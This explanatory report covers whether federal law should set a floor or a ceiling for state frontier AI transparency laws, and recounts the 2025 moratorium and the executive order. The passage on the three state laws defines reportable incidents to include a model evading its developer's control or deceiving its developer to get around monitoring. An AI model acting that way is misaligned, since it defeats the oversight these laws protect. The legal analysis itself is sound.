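# Federal Frontier AI Transparency Law and the States: Minimum Standard or Replacement

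## What a federal floor or ceiling is, and the state laws at stake

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a government office. Legislators have generally defined "frontier" models by the computing power used to train them. Three US states have such laws. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Congress had not enacted a federal counterpart by early December 2026, although members of Congress and the White House had proposed several.

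Those federal proposals divide over what should happen to the state laws. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that each state may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a single national rule that bars states from adding to it or keeping their own. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the statutory term for an event that triggers a report, and New York gives 72 hours. If Congress adopted 15 days as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Under a 15-day ceiling, New York's deadline would no longer apply, and a developer could lawfully wait two weeks before telling any government, unless lives were in immediate danger.

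Both sides rely on arguments that long predate AI. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, summarizes them. Supporters of a single national rule cite uniformity for companies that sell everywhere and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents cite the states' freedom to experiment, the closer accountability of state government, and the role of state courts in filling gaps that a federal regulator leaves.

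### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow them over contrary state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by including a clause in the statute that identifies which ones it displaces. If the statute has no such clause, or the clause does not cover the state law in question, a court may still infer preemption from the statute's structure and purpose, which is called implied preemption.

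Field preemption, one implied form, applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, or when the federal interest in the subject dominates. The Supreme Court has found it in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. It seems unlikely to apply to frontier AI for now, since Congress has enacted no scheme that could fill the field. Conflict preemption, the other implied form, applies when a company cannot comply with both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. It matters most when a federal act has no preemption clause.

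A federal statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation impliedly preempted state-law claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not cover. A drafter who wants a true floor should therefore keep the clause narrow and also state in the statute which state laws survive.

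Judges sometimes apply a presumption against preemption, under which federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". It is uncertain how much this helps a state. The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone but has decided many preemption cases without mentioning it. In a 2016 decision it suggested that the presumption does not apply when the statute contains an express preemption clause. Adkins and colleagues report that several circuits have since dropped the presumption in such cases, while one has kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. The Court has also declined to apply it where the federal government has a long record of regulating, as in maritime commerce, though a 2009 decision seemed to retreat from that. No court has settled whether a state frontier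 law is ordinary public-safety regulation, as a state would probably argue, or mainly a matter of national security and interstate commerce, as a developer challenging it would argue.

When a statute has an express preemption clause, most of the argument is about how far its words reach. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court, in a 2013 case about a towing company, saying that the task is to "identify the domain expressly pre-empted". Some phrases recur across statutes and have fairly settled meanings, so a drafter who uses one also adopts much of its case law. Four of these phrases matter for the AI bills, and the last column of the table applies each to New York's 72-hour deadline, supposing Congress had enacted a 15-day one.

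| Words in the clause | A statute that uses them | Effect | New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "relate to" | Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), on employee benefit plans | Displaces state laws connected with the subject, even ones that agree with the federal rule | Fall |
| "in addition to or different from" | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, on pesticide labels | Displaces state requirements that go further or depart from the federal ones | Fall |
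| "not identical to" | Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, on food labels | Displaces any state requirement that does not match the federal one | Fall |
| Preserves state law that is "more stringent" | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), on medical privacy | Displaces contrary state law only where it protects less | Survive |

ERISA's wording is the broadest of the four. As quoted by the reference site PolicyRisk, the clause covers state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan", and Congress used similar words for airlines and trucking. This wording overrides even a state law that copies the federal duty. The food-label clause, which overrides state requirements "not identical to" the federal ones, generally leaves such a copy in force, and the state's attorney general can keep enforcing it. The Supreme Court has likewise read the pesticide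 clause to allow state duties that match the federal labeling rules. A federal AI act with either of the narrower clauses would end New York's shorter deadline but could leave New York with a duty to enforce.

A savings clause, by contrast, lists kinds of state law that the federal act leaves in place. Its effect depends greatly on its wording (Duke University, 2022). Some preserve state statutes on a subject. Others preserve only a person's right to sue under state law, or provide that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a company from its other legal duties. Two bills with the same preemption clause can therefore leave very different amounts of state law in place.

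### What the three state laws require

The three laws share a template that California created and the other two states adopted with changes, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California passed its law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois bill, the newest of the three, passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0.

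Older accounts of New York's RAISE Act are now wrong in several places. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the rewrite, which repealed and replaced the original article, on March 27, 2026. The bill that the legislature first passed used a test based on a training cost of $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's definition has replaced that test. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones; the amended ceilings are $1 million and $3 million. The current law requires no third-party audit and has no whistleblower protection,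 but it keeps the 72-hour deadline.

All three statutes share their main definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

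Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

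A critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A federal draft of June 2026 omits that condition, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass is also an incident. The remaining category, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

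| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, at each new model's release; more detail from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
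| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
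| Ownership filing and fee | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |

The framework is the center of each law. Under California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its security for unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation. The transparency report is a shorter document about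 one model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A company that already publishes a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, can include all of this information there.

Some information reaches only the government. In all three states, public-records requests cannot be used to obtain incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must submit, normally every quarter. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why.

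Since the developer writes its own framework, a thin one can satisfy the statute. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barebones but compliant, and sees no realistic way for California to get more out of the company. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the new office a power that California lacks. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote of the legislature. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could use this power on California software companies as rigorously as a federal department might. Nobody has tested this, since the act is not yet in force, and a federal ceiling would prevent the office from using the power at all.

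Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars either party from holding a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Bullock objects that developers still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be undemanding, and that Illinois has neither a licensing system nor explicit rulemaking power to stop them. The ban on result-based payment removes the most direct form of this problem, but auditors may still be lenient in the hope of being rehired.

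Enforcement is limited under all of these state laws. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. California does, however, let employees who assess or manage these risks sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

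All three legislatures anticipated a federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then satisfies the state reporting duty, but violates the state act if it falls short of that standard. New York has the same arrangement but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois applies this approach to its whole act, provided that the federal rule also requires independent audits. These provisions would let a company file once while the state attorney general kept the power to sue, which is close to what supporters of a floor want from Congress. They work only if the federal act leaves them in force, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal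 law preempts it.

States have also set ceilings on local regulation, much as a federal ceiling would limit the states. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

Some federal drafts copy much of this template, so comparing only their disclosure duties would miss a good deal of the dispute. For each federal design, it helps to ask who must disclose, which office receives the information, who can sue a developer that fails to disclose, and what would still bind the developer if the federal office never wrote its rules or never brought a case.

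## The 2025 moratorium: barring state AI laws without a federal rule

The first federal attempt at a ceiling came in 2025, before any of the three state frontier laws existed. On May 22 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214, IAPP reported. One section barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The section's only other provision gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It placed no duty on AI developers.

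### What the House text covered

The proposed moratorium would have barred states and localities, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The full clause appears in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Automated decision systems were defined broadly and could include any process built on statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought this could reach social media algorithms and parts of state privacy laws.

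The clause left room for four kinds of state law:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people adopt it;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, documentation or civil liability, for example), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a general law imposes it equally on comparable systems without AI;
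- laws whose fees or bonds, if any, are reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems;
- provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

The text joined the first three conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to satisfy all of them. A general consumer protection statute would have failed, because its main purpose is not to promote AI. Supporters read the text differently. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market R Street Institute, took the second condition to mean that general laws could still apply to AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would be free to use consumer laws that do not target AI.

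A frontier disclosure law could not have relied on either reading, because the published safety framework is a documentation requirement aimed only at AI. Haykel expected the bar to curb New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. The exception for criminal provisions would not have saved California's later SB 53, which relies on civil penalties, although a legislature could have used that exception by making nondisclosure a crime. If the House clause had become law with the rest of the bill on July 4, 2025, California's attorney general could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035.

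The proposed moratorium was the most extreme kind of ceiling. Under a 15-day ceiling on incident reports, a developer would still have to report to someone, but under the House clause it would not have owed an AI incident report to any state or federal office. It could also have stopped publishing a safety framework, and no official could have sued over that. State laws would have stayed on the books but been unenforceable for ten years, then revived whether or not Congress had legislated. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, similarly distinguishes ordinary preemption, which replaces a state law with a federal one, from a moratorium, which suspends the state law without requiring any federal standard.

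### The broadband version and the 99–1 vote

A budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that has no real bearing on the budget. A ban on state AI laws is hard to present as a budget measure, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, attached it to broadband grants.

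The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints Cruz's text of June 5. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays states to extend internet service, and let states spend program money on AI infrastructure. A state that enforced AI laws could receive no further money from the program, and the Commerce Department could take back grants it had already made. Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress notes that the ban bound every state, even one that refused the new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the grants. He claimed that a revised version did not target the program's existing money, but the Institute for Law & AI (2025) concluded that the plain text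 most likely reached all $42.45 billion of it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the bar would override her state's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and let states keep laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition probably undid the exemption, since a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. They also thought any company facing state enforcement could sue to block it, which would have left courts to decide, law by law, which burdens were undue.

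Blackburn abandoned the deal during overnight voting on the bill. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and for privacy online, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Cruz voted to strike his own provision, MeriTalk noted.

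That margin exaggerates the opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* counted only three Republican senators who had publicly opposed the bar before the compromise: Blackburn, Ron Johnson and Josh Hawley. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and some disliked the threat to broadband grants. After the deal collapsed, voting to keep the provision had little purpose. The Center for American Progress, though it opposed the bar, attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the contortions that the reconciliation rules required, and does not treat the vote as proof that senators reject preemption.

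The moratorium's leading opponents focused mainly on issues other than frontier safety laws. Blackburn spoke about children, creators and conservatives, and Cantwell about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. A moratorium limited to model development would have avoided most of those objections, so the vote is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat one.

Supporters tried again in mid-November, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed the push the next day. This route was still subject to the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Congress again declined to include a moratorium, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), and in December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

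### Whether Congress may forbid state rules and make none

Opponents also argued that the bar was unconstitutional, relying on the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal statute had forbidden most states to authorize sports gambling. In 2014 New Jersey partly repealed its own gambling ban so that most of its casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains that the Court struck down the federal provision because Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them, which the Court calls commandeering. On this account, Congress can preempt state law only by regulating people and companies.

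The House clause looks like the kind of law *Murphy* forbids, since it addressed the states and regulated no company. An essay in Just Security described Congress's position as "we choose not to regulate, and we won't let states either" and called it likely unconstitutional. Supporters often cited as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which initially barred certain state taxes on internet access for three years. An article in Tech Policy Press replied that some scholars doubt whether even that narrow ban survives *Murphy*.

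Farlow responds in a Vanderbilt law journal that Congress's power over interstate commerce clearly covers such a moratorium. This does not answer the objection, because Congress can also regulate sports gambling under that power, and the Court decided *Murphy* on how Congress had used it.

Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, offers a stronger defense in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He thinks broad preemption with no federal standard would be a bad idea but lawful. He starts from the Airline Deregulation Act, which also forbids states to enforce certain laws. The *Murphy* Court approved that act because, whatever its phrasing, it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules on fares, routes and services. An AI moratorium could likewise be understood as giving private parties a right not to be subject to state AI laws.

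Riggs then takes up the claim that Congress must regulate a subject before it can preempt state law on it. He knows of no Supreme Court decision that struck down an express preemption clause for lacking an accompanying regulatory scheme. Courts do look for such a scheme in field preemption cases, but only to work out whether Congress meant to preempt, and an explicit clause settles that. He gives the example of a drug-labeling statute with a valid preemption clause, whose labeling duties Congress later repeals. The clause has not changed, so it is hard to see how the repeal could turn it into a command to the states. The 1992 gambling statute did regulate private operators in a neighboring provision, and the Court still struck it down.

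He concedes that historical practice favors the other side, because Congress ordinarily regulates when it preempts. His reading of *Murphy* seems better than the claim that the opinion requires a regulatory scheme, but it extends the airline example. The right the Court described there was subject to federal constraints, while a moratorium would create a right with no new ones. No court has ruled on this extension, since the clause never became law. As Riggs suggests, a drafter could reduce the risk by providing that nobody is liable under the state laws in question. A genuine funding condition raises a smaller *Murphy* problem, because a state can refuse the money. The objection has less force against a bill that places real federal duties on developers, so states cannot count on *Murphy* to protect their disclosure laws from every federal ceiling.

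### The patchwork argument and the reply

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that complying with many different state laws would be costly. The Committee for Justice, which supported a moratorium, counted more than 1,080 AI-related bills in the 2025 state sessions, many with incompatible definitions of AI. Meta told the White House in April 2025 that state rules would raise compliance costs, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and OpenAI and Google argued that such rules would hold the technology back.

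The number of bills shows legislative interest but is poor evidence of cost, because companies comply with laws in force and few state AI protections had taken effect. IAPP reported that Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of state privacy laws "not ideal" but said it had become "manageable" because the states had settled on similar concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way. The frontier laws later did converge, at least in their definitions, but not in their deadlines or audits.

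Obernolte said that the moratorium was meant to help small companies, which cannot afford to comply with fifty sets of rules. Opponents partly agreed. Haykel accepts that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs, and the Center for American Progress says that startups' concerns may not be baseless. This is a serious point for state laws on hiring or chatbots, but it hardly applies to the state frontier laws, whose heavier duties fall only on large developers.

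Supporters also appealed to interstate commerce and to competition abroad, chiefly with China. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told reporters, as quoted in Fortune (2025). That is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but the House clause did not include one. At a House hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. The comparison weakens his side's case, because the European Union had adopted its own AI Act, with binding duties, the year before. Supporters' prediction that state rules would make the United States lose its lead was untested, since no state had a frontier AI law at the time.

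Obernolte's argument about timing was harder to answer. He said state legislatures become attached to their own frameworks and then resist a federal one, as they had with privacy. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, similarly argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits. The three state frontier laws passed since then support this argument to some extent. The Center for American Progress draws the opposite lesson from the privacy fight. It blames industry for opposing the federal bills that would have unified the rules, and it argues that conflict between jurisdictions often makes Congress act, as when courts disagreed in the 1990s about online platforms' liability. If so, barring state laws for ten years would have removed the pressure for a federal one.

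The main reply, from conservatives as well as Democrats, was that states act because Congress does not. In a Fox News opinion piece, Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation called states the first line of defense against large technology companies and objected that the moratorium offered no federal safeguards in exchange. State lawmakers of both parties signed a letter against the moratorium. The Transparency Coalition counts 520 signatures, 260 of them Republican, while MeriTalk reports "more than 260", which may be the Republican share alone.

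Opponents' best evidence was Haykel's review of enacted laws in five policy areas, which rated how likely the moratorium was to void each one. He judged an Illinois law on AI in hiring and a Utah law on chatbot disclosure likely to be void, a Texas privacy law possibly void, and rules on how California and New Hampshire agencies use AI unlikely to be affected. These are an advocate's predictions, and he grants that a court might read the clause more narrowly, but readers can check each one against the text.

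Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave a weaker example: a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. A judge had already let the lawsuit over his death proceed, so the case shows that courts can hear such claims without an AI-specific state law. Supporters of the moratorium said it would not block such suits.

None of this evidence concerned catastrophic risk or safety frameworks, because no state yet had a frontier law with results to examine. At the hearing where Obernolte defended the moratorium, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked it as "blanket immunity" for technology companies. In June 2026 the two released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models but not their use, according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state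 AI rules*.

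## The December 2025 executive order and the White House proposals to Congress

After Congress declined for a second time to bar state AI laws, President Trump tried to restrain them by executive order. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its goal is a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones, and Trump presented executive action as a stopgap until Congress enacts that standard.

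President Trump argued in the order that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The only state law he named was Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and health care. He did not mention California's SB 53, which was already law, or New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature.

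### What a president can do to state law

An executive order overrides state law under the Supremacy Clause only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has given him none over state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order's drafters seem to have accepted this limit, since no section declares a state law void and officials must carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law". The law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

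What a president does control is the conduct of federal officials, and Trump gave them four main instructions.

| Instruction | Deadline | Effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general forms an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | None until a court rules |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | None directly, but a listing can lead to a lawsuit or a loss of grants |
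| Commerce denies listed states part of their broadband money; other agencies consider similar conditions on their own grants | March 11, 2026 for the broadband notice | The law stays in force, but keeping it costs the state money |
| Two White House advisers draft a preemption bill | None | None unless Congress enacts it |

Trump also gave instructions to two commissions, the FCC and the FTC, whose power to displace state law is a separate question.

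The task force needs a legal ground for each suit, and the order lists interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, and anything else the attorney general considers unlawful. Conflict with federal regulations is a weak ground for challenging the state frontier laws, because hardly any of those regulations concern frontier models. On interstate commerce, the Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effects fall mostly outside the state. That ruling weakens the objection a developer could raise that SB 53 governs models built and used far from California. The government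 would have to show an excessive burden, which is difficult when the heavier duties fall only on large developers, several of which already publish similar documents.

The First Amendment may be the more serious threat to the state frontier laws. The order requires Commerce to list any law that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. This provision bears more directly on the state frontier laws than any other in the order, because those laws mostly require disclosure. Courts tend to accept a duty to publish plain facts more readily than a duty to publish judgments, and a safety framework contains both.

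The grant conditions instead leave the state law valid but withhold federal money because of it. Trump chose the broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use for the same purpose in June 2025, but the order covers only its "non-deployment funds", the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Congress set the program's terms, so a president has less freedom to add conditions than Cruz would have had by statute. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union raised this objection in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), and the order withholds the funds only as far as federal law allows.

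Agencies have more freedom with discretionary grants because they choose the recipients. Trump asked them to consider requiring any state that already has an offending law to promise not to enforce it during the grant. Only California's attorney general can recover civil penalties under SB 53, so a promise binding that office would suspend those penalties entirely.

### What the order had produced by December 2026

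The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026. No other agency met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced its list or its broadband notice, both more than a month late. The Washington Legal Foundation found both still missing on June 22. Whether Commerce published them later in the year is unconfirmed. The order bars only states on the list from the broadband money, so the delay also stalled that penalty.

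Commerce had therefore named no state frontier law by late June, though supporters of the order had pressed it to look at one. In February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the Colorado act and the RAISE Act. In the letter, which Evans's office published, they warned that a patchwork of state rules could cede AI leadership to China and argued that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. That is a fair argument against a law about biased hiring software but a weaker one against the RAISE Act, because no general consumer law requires a developer to publish its safety framework or report critical safety incidents.

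The White House showed its view of state frontier laws more plainly in Utah. A Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, had sponsored HB 286, which would have required developers of large frontier models to publish safety and child protection plans, assess risks and report certain incidents to the state. In mid-February the White House sent a one-page memo that called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Roll Call noted that the memo gave no legal reasons. The bill never came to a vote. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia attributed this to the memo. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo. If Fiefia is right, the informal memo did more to stop a frontier transparency law than any instruction in the order.

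The Justice Department took part in two cases that xAI had started, neither about a frontier law. xAI sued Colorado on April 9 to block its algorithmic discrimination act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court allowed it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). xAI relied on the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause. The department instead argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to guard against unintended bias but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case, Fox News reported. The equal protection argument has no obvious use against SB 53 or the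 RAISE Act, since neither tells developers how to treat protected groups. xAI's arguments about compelled disclosure would apply to those laws more easily.

No court ruled on them. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The administration could count the replacement as a success, but the lawsuit may have been only part of the reason for it. Polis had signed the original act reluctantly in 2024 and had worried about its effect on technology companies ever since.

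In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its opinion in someone else's lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). As of August 20, the judge was still considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

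The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and state procurement appear only in its instruction to draft a bill, although ZwillGen described child safety as carved out of the federal preemption effort. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a state law on any of those subjects.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. By early December, there were no publicly known lawsuits against California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws, and no publicly known cases of a federal agency withholding a grant because of those laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, though often with narrower bills than before.

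Officials did not divide neatly along party lines. Roll Call found supporters of AI regulation in Colorado, California and Texas ready to go ahead, but expected lawmakers close to the administration to take its threats more seriously. Yet some Republican state legislators resisted. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who sponsored a chatbot safety bill, told NPR that federal action "just takes too long". Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, said she would welcome a strong federal law but wanted states free to legislate until one existed. Fiefia also wanted a national framework, but only through Congress.

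The office of Colorado's attorney general, the defendant in the xAI case, declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the case, CNA reported. State attorneys general may be more active in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won that office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. None of the five states has a frontier law, so their new attorneys general would have to rely on other statutes, such as those against deceptive business practices.

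### What the White House asked Congress to displace

Trump had ordered a bill, and the White House responded with a four-page list of proposals, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated March 20. It covers seven subjects, including children, copyright, free speech and jobs, and ends with preemption of state law. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called it a non-binding list of recommendations with the underlying goal of preempting state regulation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that only Congress could give companies certainty.

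The White House proposed, as a general rule, that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It then named the kinds of law it wanted Congress to preserve or displace. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Kind of state law | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General laws enforced against AI developers and users, including laws on fraud, children and consumers | Preserve | A deceptive-practices suit over a false safety claim |
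| Zoning for AI infrastructure | Preserve | A limit on where a data center may be |
| Rules for the state's own use of AI | Preserve | Limits on AI in policing |
| Regulation of AI development | Displace | SB 53's published safety framework |
| Undue burdens on using AI for something lawful without it | Displace | A special license for tutors who use AI |
| Penalties on developers for a third party's unlawful conduct | Displace | Liability for a customer's cyberattack |

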